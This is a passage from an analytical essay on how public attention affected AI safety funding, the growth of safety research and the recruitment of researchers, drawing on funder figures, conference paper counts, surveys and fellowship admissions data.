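Some new money appeared soon after the 2023 warnings. In October 2023, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, and in December OpenAI announced $10 million in research grants. Manifund reports that the AI Safety Fund paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and now appears to be winding down, whereas Downs would expect programmes founded at a peak in public attention to outlast that peak.

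The rapid growth in 2025 could be a delayed response to the public attention of 2023. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gives a different explanation in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He writes that in early 2025 his technical team saw that more capable models had made AI safety experiments more practical. A lack of useful research ideas was no longer the main constraint, so the team invited proposals and made more than 200 grants. If he is right, advances in AI caused much of the increase by giving donors better projects to fund.

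Berger warned in March 2026 that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to almost triple. New models, serious hacking incidents and heavy news coverage all came in between, so it is impossible to tell from the increase alone which of them mattered.

Comparing AI safety with other causes is more informative, because the same donors also fund work that did not have AI's publicity. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. Its AI safety commitments also more than doubled in 2025. In July 2026, Coefficient announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, up from an earlier commitment of $175 million for the year, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026).

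Greater wealth and a decision to spend it sooner would explain growth in all three causes. GiveWell attributes the earlier $175 million commitment partly to a rise in Good Ventures' assets and its desire to spend them faster. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", the pace at which giving uses up a fortune.

Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison because AI may help people make biological weapons, so worry about AI could raise funding for both fields. Global health is a better comparison, and the growth in its funding suggests that a good part of the rise in AI safety funding would have happened with much less news coverage.

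### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's November 2026 guide lists how much each of 13 funders expects to give to AI safety in 2026. Several entries are estimates or targets.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Rounded |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No published list of AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target from a web page since removed |
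| Macroscopic | $100 million | A maximum that covers other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | A fundraising plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Some recommendations may change |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Pools money from other donors and funds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Based on private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | An estimate |
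| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Coefficient helps to fund it |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | An estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $8 million | Includes grants by the Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Overlaps with Lightcone Commons |

The amounts add up to about $1.85 billion, 54% of it from Coefficient. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot gives it to a researcher. Removing BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund would eliminate the clearest overlaps. This would also remove some money that was counted only once, but the total would still be $1.78 billion and Coefficient's share 56%. Double counting therefore matters much less than whether the OpenAI Foundation and Longview reach their expected amounts.

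The same guide puts the 2025 total at about $566 million, with 72% from Coefficient. The fall in Coefficient's share to 54% in 2026 may exaggerate how much the field has diversified, because the guide has no 2025 figure for Astralis and several of the 2026 amounts are only hoped for.

Separate funds can also depend on the same person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on existential risk, grew from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the fund's longstanding donor, is providing $34 million of the main 2026 round. Almost all of the increase came from Moskovitz, who had already been funding AI safety work for a decade and joined as a second donor with $29 million.

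Because funding is so concentrated, totals are a limited guide to the effect of public attention. If publicity doubled the number of people who give $1,000 a year, the increase would be smaller than the rounding in Coefficient's budget figure.

### What happened to small donors

The Long-Term Future Fund, which accepted donations from the public, granted $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. This drop might suggest that small donors stopped giving just as AI became widely known. The fund closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

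A shortage of donations probably did not cause the fall, since the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it had granted in all of 2025. One of its managers explains in *Closing the LTFF* that many of the grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable, and newer funders had started making similar grants. The decline is therefore poor evidence about donors' interest.

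A 2023 appeal is a better test. Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 to every $1 that others gave the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million. Linch's *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* reported about $3.3 million in additional funding, including the match. An update to Caleb's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) shows that donors had exhausted the match by 21 December, about four months after the appeal began, so they must have given at least $1.75 million.

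The appeal came during the second wave, so publicity may have made donors more generous. But they also received a direct request, as in the Ice Bucket Challenge, and could have their gifts tripled. Many probably already followed effective altruism.

Giving through Manifund provides a rough check for the third wave. Users and the platform's grantmakers gave $5.9 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. Without the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants, the totals are about $4.2 million and $4.3 million, which puts 2026 on course for growth of roughly a quarter. Some of the remaining money still comes from wealthy people, so it may not represent small donors well. The growth does not look like the surge that McCarthy and Zald would expect from people who give according to the news.

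Small donors have also lost some of the places where they used to give. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) notes that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund as well. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund and takes donations of any size. But Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors, has not evaluated the new team. Someone who reads an alarming article and wants to give $100 may find it harder to choose a recipient than they would have in 2023.

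Even a large increase in donations from the public would be small compared with what the major funders give. If ordinary donors gave $5 million a year and publicity raised that tenfold, their $50 million would be less than 3% of the 2026 total. That money could matter far more to an organisation that large donors avoid.

### The reasons donors give

Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving faster. First, many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, as does the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, who cites progress in capabilities, AI companies' revenue and daily experience with the models. Second, Coefficient expects much more philanthropic money to arrive and wants to build organisations that can use it. It does not list public concern as a reason for moving faster.

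Berger argues that philanthropy should not wait for public opinion. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he defended "non-majoritarian" giving, to causes with a strong ethical argument but no prospect of winning a majority vote. He recalled that people found the organisation's interest in AI safety "really weird" ten years ago. Berger was sceptical too, but he writes in his letter that he changed his mind as measurements of AI's abilities kept rising.

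Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, offers a similar explanation. It calls the risks of AI "no longer hypothetical" and points to the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to break into computer networks.

These statements count against a large effect of publicity on established donors, but they don't rule one out. Professional grantmakers would rather say that evidence persuaded them than that headlines did, and they may not know how much each mattered. Public attention can also affect funding indirectly. If voters' concern makes an AI testing law more likely to pass, a grant to the people drafting it becomes a better investment, and the donor can truthfully cite that opportunity without mentioning public opinion.

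Publicity can also put donors off. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process has said it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Groups that attract attention this way may therefore lose some funding.

### Donors who arrived after AI became prominent

The study of disaster relief suggests that publicity mainly sways undecided donors. If so, its effect should be clearest among new donors. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, is one of the most plausible examples. He and his sister Lisa founded their Global Technology Risk Foundation in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. In September 2026 he committed €50 million over three to seven years, or roughly €7–17 million a year, which is a substantial sum for early-stage projects.

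The timing of the gift is consistent with public attention having prompted it, but an investor who follows technology for a living could have learned about ChatGPT without press coverage. Attributing the gift to public attention would require knowing how he became concerned and whether he would have given the money to AI safety anyway.

Astralis has brought in a broader group of donors. It pools money from well over a dozen people in several countries and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, according to Manifund, and planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. This pattern could result from rising public concern or from good fundraising among rich people who already knew one another.

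Astralis and Beckers's fund together account for about $110 million of the 2026 total, or 6%. Even if all of that money were due to publicity, it would not explain most of the field's growth. However, that share excludes new donors who give through Coefficient or Longview. In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna across all its causes, more than twice the 2024 amount.

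The OpenAI Foundation, a much larger newcomer, owns a large stake in OpenAI and took its present form through the company's 2025 restructuring. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of them. Public concern may have influenced the choice of subjects, since far more people worry about children's use of chatbots than about loss of control, but the money came from the company's success.

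Traditional American foundations have also responded, mostly by funding work outside AI safety. In October 2025, ten of them, including the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme whose priorities include democracy, education and jobs. Public attention to AI may have helped bring in this money.

There are small exceptions. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss AI risks.

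Funding announced during a wave of interest may also never be paid. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the money does not seem to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

### How AI company shares create donors

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares. While a company is private, those shares can make someone rich on paper without providing much cash to give away. A stock market listing lets shareholders sell and gives the shares a public price, which makes them easier to donate.

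Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth could far exceed everything in Manifund's table. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, each reportedly owned about 1.8% of the company, a stake worth $6.8 billion at its $380 billion valuation. Together, 80% of their stakes would come to about $38 billion. Smith cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, annual giving would be nearly $40 billion.

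Only part of this would go to AI safety. The pledges are not legally binding, share prices can fall, and donors may prefer medicine or education. But even 5% of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, more than the field's expected total funding for 2026.

A more capable model is an unusually direct common cause of public attention and donations from AI company employees. It makes news, and it also attracts customers, which raises the value of the developer's shares and gives its employees more to donate.

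Publicity about danger could even reduce the value of the Anthropic co-founders' pledges. If a scandal lowered the company's value by 1%, the pledges would lose about $380 million, more than Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2025. Investors' confidence might recover quickly, but a successful campaign against a company could cost the field more than it raised from the public.

The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends partly on their valuations. A crash would remove funding, and a boom could make safety groups reluctant to criticise the companies that enriched their donors. Some funders try to avoid this conflict of interest. When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might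 affect.

### Why more money may not mean more grants

Before a foundation can spend new money, someone has to find projects, check them and decide how much to give. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on increasing its impact. In late 2025, its technical safety team had three people investigating grants. A new AI grantmaker there could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year.

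A shortage of grantmakers can hide the effect of public attention on funding. Suppose a foundation has $500 million available and ten grantmakers, each of whom can responsibly assess $30 million a year, so it gives away $300 million. If publicity brings in another $200 million, grants stay at $300 million that year because nobody has time to assess more. If the foundation hires five more grantmakers the next year, grants rise to $450 million. Someone comparing grants with headlines would miss the donors' response in the first year and might attribute the second year's increase to that year's news instead of the new staff.

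Coefficient has also enabled each grantmaker to work faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Its spending can therefore rise quickly even if the amount of money available stays the same.

Some critics dispute that a lack of grantmakers explains unspent money, pointing out that several established organisations could each use another $10 million. Coefficient's staff reply that some of these organisations are waiting for a review, while others want to rely less on a single funder or would use the extra money less well. The Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with the equivalent of about one full-time employee, compared with roughly $13 million for each of Coefficient's 75. The fund may do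 less to investigate grants or create new organisations, but the difference suggests that how much a funder can give with a given number of staff depends partly on how it chooses to work.

*Closing the LTFF* also expresses doubt that a shortage of evaluation hours is the biggest obstacle to spending billions well. It puts more weight on noticing important considerations that others have missed, and acting on them. Hiring more people would help with that only if they had unusually good judgement.

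Small projects can still be short of money. A 2026 funding round run by grantmaking.ai attracted 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the round funded 33. Extra donations would probably have become grants quickly, because reviewers had already assessed the projects. A campaign that raises $2 million for such a round could increase activity sooner than one that adds $200 million to the money a large foundation has yet to grant.

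### Whether extinction risk took money from present harms

Headlines about extinction did not reliably distract readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but foundations have limited budgets.

Records from 2023 show no sign of a collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, a rise from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the AI industry, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. MacArthur's grants to a third group, AI for the People, rose from $100,000 a year to $175,000.

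Three organisations are a small sample, and the foundations may have settled the August grants before the extinction statement appeared in May. Nobody knows what the groups would have received without the publicity about extinction. The objection about timing is weaker for later commitments. On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and related public concerns. Humanity AI followed two years later.

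The two kinds of work also have mostly different donors. Money from Moskovitz or Tallinn for alignment research does not come out of Ford's budget, and neither man would necessarily have funded research on biased hiring software instead. Funding for one kind is more likely to displace funding for the other inside a foundation that supports both. Packard's $150,000 grant for the scientists' dialogues in 2026 came from its programme on just societies, democracy, rights and governance. The programme might otherwise have spent the money on present harms, though any loss to that work was tiny.

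AI safety could also have drawn money from the other causes its donors support. Jacco did a quick analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for other catastrophic risks. He concluded that the extra AI money was either new or came from causes such as global health. A reader objected that several well-known groups working on other catastrophes had shrunk. Jacco left out smaller funders, which could explain some of the disagreement. The $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026 makes it unlikely that Coefficient was still moving money from global health to AI safety by then.

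## How researchers entered AI safety

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical researchers increased from 300 to 600, and people working on policy, governance and advocacy from 100 to 500. The 2023 wave of publicity came during that period, but so did ChatGPT and its successors, and the estimates depend heavily on how staff were counted.

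### Who was hired, and when

Technical staff numbers grew slowly from 2010 until about 2020 and then began to climb quickly. This was two or three years before the extinction statement, so the publicity of 2023 did not start the climb. Growth in policy and advocacy work did pick up around 2023, but not dramatically, since a straight line fits those numbers well from 2010 onwards.

McAleese also has an old forecast, from a curve fitted to the 2022 data, of 484 technical staff in 2025. The new count was 604. The extra 120 may not all be due to publicity and other events after 2022, because the two counts used different lists of organisations, and 50 of the 604 people work at a single new employer, the UK's AI Security Institute.

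Government hiring is the best evidence that the 2023 wave of attention had an effect. McAleese lists 75 people at the UK institute, including policy staff, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of these bodies existed in 2022, and together they employ about one in eight of the people counted. This fits Downs's expectation that institutions founded at a peak of concern remain afterwards. Ministers may not have been responding to public alarm, though. They could see for themselves what GPT-4 did, and in 2021 the European Commission had already proposed the law that the AI Office helps to enforce.

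The fivefold rise in policy and advocacy staff is probably overstated. About 290 of these staff work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese put the whole category at 100. If that estimate were right, those organisations would have had to triple their staff in three years. More likely, the estimate was too low or used a narrower definition. The doubling of technical staff seems more reliable.

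McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Readers who worked at some of them thought the estimates were too high or too low. One at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. Another, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put its technical staff at 18 rather than the 10 listed. That reader also objected that counting people at AI safety organisations leaves out academics who study safety without calling themselves safety researchers, and McAleese agreed.

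### The growth in papers by outsiders

Conference papers give some idea of how many people that leaves out. In 2026 researchers used a language model to identify AI safety papers by title and abstract. They covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
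| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

They also searched the papers for signs of ties to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such ties. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text they could get had them. Papers with these ties to the dedicated field increased thirtyfold, while papers without them rose from four to 804.

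These figures have gaps too. A language model judging abstracts can't cleanly separate safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness and factual accuracy. The number of papers is also a poor guide to the number of safety researchers, since a professor who publishes ten papers a year may devote one of them to safety. And the count leaves out blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where much of the dedicated field publishes. Only nine papers in eight years were about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Yet McAleese lists two organisations that work mainly on AI control, Redwood Research and Luthien, so the dedicated field's share of all safety research is probably larger than its share of these papers.

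Even so, most of the growth came from people outside the field, and the warnings of early 2023 may have helped draw them in. The share of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, about when research begun after those warnings would have reached the conferences.

But research prompted by ChatGPT itself would have reached them at the same time. Before 2022, few academics had a capable chatbot to experiment on. Afterwards they had several, and users kept finding ways to make the chatbots misbehave, which gave researchers obvious problems to work on. Companies that sell chatbots want those problems solved whether or not anyone fears extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers fall under four headings: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). By contrast,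 34 papers were about scheming and deception.

Some of these authors hardly had to change their research to enter AI safety. A researcher who spent the 2010s fooling image classifiers can use much the same skills to fool chatbots, and Myers's work on scientists changing topic suggests that researchers need little incentive to make such a small change. Others may have done the same research as before and put "safety" in the abstract because reviewers had come to favor the word. Such relabeling would be an effect of attention, but it would not add researchers to the field.

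### What researchers say brought them in

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or might do, "longtermist priority work", its term for work to improve the very long-run future, much of it on AI. Open Philanthropy guessed that the typical respondent spent about three hours on the questionnaire. It asked how they had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's arguments about extinction.

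Another person was involved in 79 of 217 cases, or 36%. That person was usually an ordinary friend, partner or relative, since no individual came up more than twice. About 2% mentioned a podcast. Wait But Why, a popular blog that had explained Bostrom's ideas to a large readership, got surprisingly many mentions, half as many as Giving What We Can.

The median year of first contact was 2015, in the middle of the wave of attention to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but this is weaker evidence of the book's influence than it seems. Open Philanthropy had asked its advisers to suggest people who had come to their attention since 2017, and newcomers usually take a few years to get noticed, so the median would likely have fallen in the mid-2010s even without the book.

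Coefficient ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its capacity-building team, which funds courses, fellowships and student groups, reports the results. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations as well as promising people early in their careers. They listed the four most important influences on their careers, with no set options to choose from. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Effective altruism conferences came next with 12%, then the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, with 11%. Bostrom's writing got 4%. No newspaper or broadcaster appears on the published list, which includes influences that only five people mentioned.

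That team had funded many of the programmes that did well, and the post is an appeal for more people to run them. But the question was open-ended, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the funder's bias, and broader surveys of effective altruists support the same conclusion.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* contains one clear case of mass media bringing people in. Among those who got involved in effective altruism that year, 15.2% had first heard of it on a podcast, almost as many as through a personal contact (17.1%) or 80,000 Hours (16.5%). Of the podcast listeners who gave details, 59% named Sam Harris's show. Harris had interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, that year and publicly pledged to give money away. If that share holds for the whole podcast group, about 9% of the year's recruits first heard of effective altruism on Harris's show.

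The Harris effect is more convincing than most because nothing comparable happened to effective altruism that year. But these recruits joined a broad movement in which many people care mainly about global poverty or animals, and hearing about the movement is very different from doing AI research. The effect also faded. In the latest survey, from 2024, podcasts had become a less common source of recent recruits.

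Friends were again the most common source in 2024, at 17.9%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 15.8% and books, articles and blog posts at 12.7%. Few respondents cited news coverage. Of 65 people who had first heard of effective altruism through an article, three named a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill, and another three had been reading about the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a notorious donor to the movement. Among highly engaged members, 61% said personal contact had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the rest.

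The 80,000 Hours figures need a correction because nearly a fifth of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers its share of first contacts from 15.8% to 11.5%. The organization is also hard to classify, because people may first encounter it through a video call with a careers adviser or through its website, podcast or advertisements, which are closer to mass media than to a friend.

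### Why these answers understate the news

People remember the step that felt decisive. A student might see a television report about AI at 16, think no more about it, and join a university group at 19 because a flatmate goes. If asked at 25 what influenced her, she would name the group. The group did influence her, but she might have ignored it if she hadn't seen the report, and her flatmate may have joined because of news coverage.

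Surveys of people in the field also miss everyone who left or never got in. Suppose that in one year a news story interests 10,000 people in AI safety, and conversations with friends interest another 100. Five years later, 10 of the first group and 20 of the second work in the field. A survey would then show that friends recruited twice as many people as the news did. It can't show that one in five of those who heard from friends ended up working in the field, compared with one in a thousand of those who saw the story. It also doesn't show that a third fewer of these people would be in the field without the story.

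*The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes one career whose causes are hard to separate. Somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 let him start research on the side. He joined a fellowship in early 2023 and afterwards founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and had 19 technical staff by McAleese's count. In a survey, he could credit the book, the person who gave it to him, the grant or the fellowship. If the publicity of 2014–15 helped that copy reach him, it took eight years to lead to an organisation, and by then most people would have attributed the founding to ChatGPT.

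Another person in the same post concluded in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know people were trying to make it safe until he met some of them at college. He could have learned from news coverage that the field existed, but he got the job through a retreat, a teaching post at a training camp and an internship.

The effective altruism movement did not grow in 2023, despite mass interest in AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that engagement with the centre's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20–25% in 2025. Bankman-Fried's disgrace is the most likely reason for the fall, so attention to AI may still have had some effect. But the fall shows that a field can miss out on a wave of interest if the organisations that usually welcome newcomers are in trouble.

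Another limitation of all these surveys is that they reached people through effective altruism and its funders, while most of the researchers who wrote those 804 outside papers belong to neither. Hardly anything is known about why that group, now the larger one, took up safety research.

### From nine million views to a career

Since 2025, 80,000 Hours has tried to reach a mass audience directly. The first long video on its AI in Context channel dramatised "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which humans lose control of AI within a few years. Messinger (2025) reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the video had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and that the team had hoped for 50,000 at most. In 2026 the video team reported that it had passed 10 million views.

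The video cost about $160,000, including roughly 450 hours of staff time. People watched it for 1.4 million hours, so each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents. Messinger writes that the team has no good data on who watches or whether watching changes what they do. He guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

The video would be a bargain even if only a small share of its viewers changed careers. If each view was a different person and one viewer in 100,000 switched to AI safety because of the video, that would be 89 people, at about $1,800 each. At one in a million it would be nine people, at about $18,000 each, which is still cheap for a career. At one in 10,000 it would be 890 people, an increase of four-fifths on McAleese's count of the field, which people would surely have noticed.

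The evidence cannot distinguish nine people from 89, and a survey of viewers would not detect changes this rare. It would be much easier to ask everyone who applies for a safety job or fellowship what they had watched and when they first became interested. Some would give the video too much credit, but researchers would at least have people to count.

Viewers who look for work after watching videos about AI safety may not end up in safety research. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* assumed that 1% of viewers would consider changing career, and noticed that three of the top five jobs on the linked page were at companies building advanced AI.

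One cost comparison of AI safety video channels, from September 2025, multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by scores for the quality of its audience and message, then divided by the channel's cost. Good channels scored 150–300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video or buying a Super Bowl advertisement yields about eight minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality.

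The scores are largely one person's judgement, and the raw data were also unreliable. One creator replied that the estimate got his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. His figures raised his short clips from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar. The ranking's author defended the higher costs, arguing that unpaid work still takes someone's time.

The same creator raises a more basic objection in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*: minutes watched don't show whether viewers act. A little-known channel called Siliconversations made a video solely to get people to email their representatives about AI, using a tool built by ControlAI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A more polished film that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, as far as the creator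 could learn, led to many fewer emails.

Like the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this suggests that the request matters at least as much as the persuasion. But sending an email took 17 seconds, by Siliconversations' estimate. A ranking by emails sent would favour videos that ask for something easy, and would not count a video's role in starting a viewer on a four-year path into research. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* concedes this.

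There is a little evidence that people took that path. When about 50 people were asked for the ranking which AI safety videos they watched, all of them thought first of Robert Miles, who has been explaining the subject on YouTube for about ten years. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. By a rough estimate, people have watched his channel for about 32 million minutes, compared with 84 million for the AI 2027 video alone. Three people's recollections are weak evidence, and Miles had a long head start, but a small audience that returns for years may well produce more researchers than a huge one that watches for ten minutes.

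### Whether the field is short of interest

A viewer who decides to change career still has to find someone willing to train or hire them. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, is one of the main ways into the field. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the figures for its summer 2026 programme.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
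|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS has plenty of applicants, with more than 17 for every offer. The waiting list held 63 people whom a mentor's team had wanted and ranked but who got no offer. The programme could have grown by half by admitting them.

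Mentors were also looking for more than enthusiasm. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) compares applicants by how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, they had already tried. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, you could use that number to identify the ranked one about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Applicants' views about AI were a better predictor. Applicants also put AI risks in order of importance, and MATS scored them on how closely they matched its own reference order. Mentors' teams ranked 15.1% of the fifth who matched best, compared with 3.8% of the fifth who matched worst. People drawn in by a campaign about jobs or chatbots might well fall in that bottom fifth.

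Some of the rejected applicants would have done well, because the selection is not very accurate. In MATS (2026), an overview of five rounds of applications, a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The application forms as a whole explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in those ratings, depending on the round. The link is weak partly because mentors rated only the people who got in, who were all fairly strong.

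Mentors' ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four successive rounds, even as the number of applicants grew. The ratings should have risen if the larger pools contained more outstanding people. Perhaps they stayed flat because mentors judge each group by its own standard, or because most of the extra applicants are not admitted.

Employers describe a similar problem. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that hiring managers have money and clearly need staff but find few candidates good enough. Their organisations are growing so fast that every recruit has to be worth a busy manager's time and ready to lead others soon. On one Anthropic safety team, 18 people reported to the same manager. Kidd runs a training programme, so he has a reason to think the field needs training,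 but 80,000 Hours has also seen a problem with candidate quality. It asked 91 organisations about its job board, which also covers other causes, and learned of about 181 new placements. According to its *Half-year update* (2026), the board was also sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024.

Applications are growing faster than jobs. Kidd said that MATS applications were growing by 40–70% a year and, citing McAleese, that the field was growing by about 25%. If applications rise by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, there will be roughly 70% more applicants for each job after three years. Applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, had grown by about 370% in a year. Kidd thought this was probably due to advertising, which MATS had also started doing. Some of the apparent surge in public interest therefore comes from the field's own advertising.

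Training researchers costs much more than attracting attention. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. If the 89 hypothetical recruits from the AI 2027 video all took part, their twelve-week stipends would total about $1.5 million, nearly ten times the cost of the video. They would also fill most of the places in a round the size of summer 2026's.

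Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, counting independent researchers who live on grants. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, none of which publicity can provide. But only 123 alumni answered, and MATS warns that they were mostly the successful ones. People who can beat 16 other applicants for a place might also have found safety jobs without the fellowship.

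Comparing the fellows with the people on the waiting list could show whether the training places brought more people into AI safety. Mentors were nearly as interested in the 63 people on the list as in those who got offers. If 80% of the fellows and 70% of the people who stayed on the list work in AI safety in two years' time, the places added little, and determined people were finding their own way into the field. If only 20% of those who stayed on the list do, a shortage of training places was limiting the field, and a campaign that doubled the number of applicants would mostly have lengthened the waiting list.

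MATS has moved from two programmes a year to three, which adds places but requires more mentors. Mentors come from the same small group of experienced researchers whom employers want as managers, and few people who first heard of AI safety last year can join that group soon. Publicity could bring in mentors sooner if it reached people who already run research teams in other fields. Kidd said MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, though there are few enough of them to contact individually, without publicity.

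## What AI companies did under public pressure

A company can respond to bad publicity within days, much faster than a student can change careers or a foundation can assess a grant. The timing of its decisions is therefore better evidence of what caused them. Since 2023, AI companies have come under heavy public pressure at least five times, over harms ranging from fake nude photographs to human extinction. Some gave up revenue, speed or control in ways that outsiders could check. But the companies often had other reasons to act, including lawsuits, pressure from regulators and staff, and the results of their own tests.

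### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI would probably have waited even without the letter, since Altman had criticised it and the company was still building on GPT-4.

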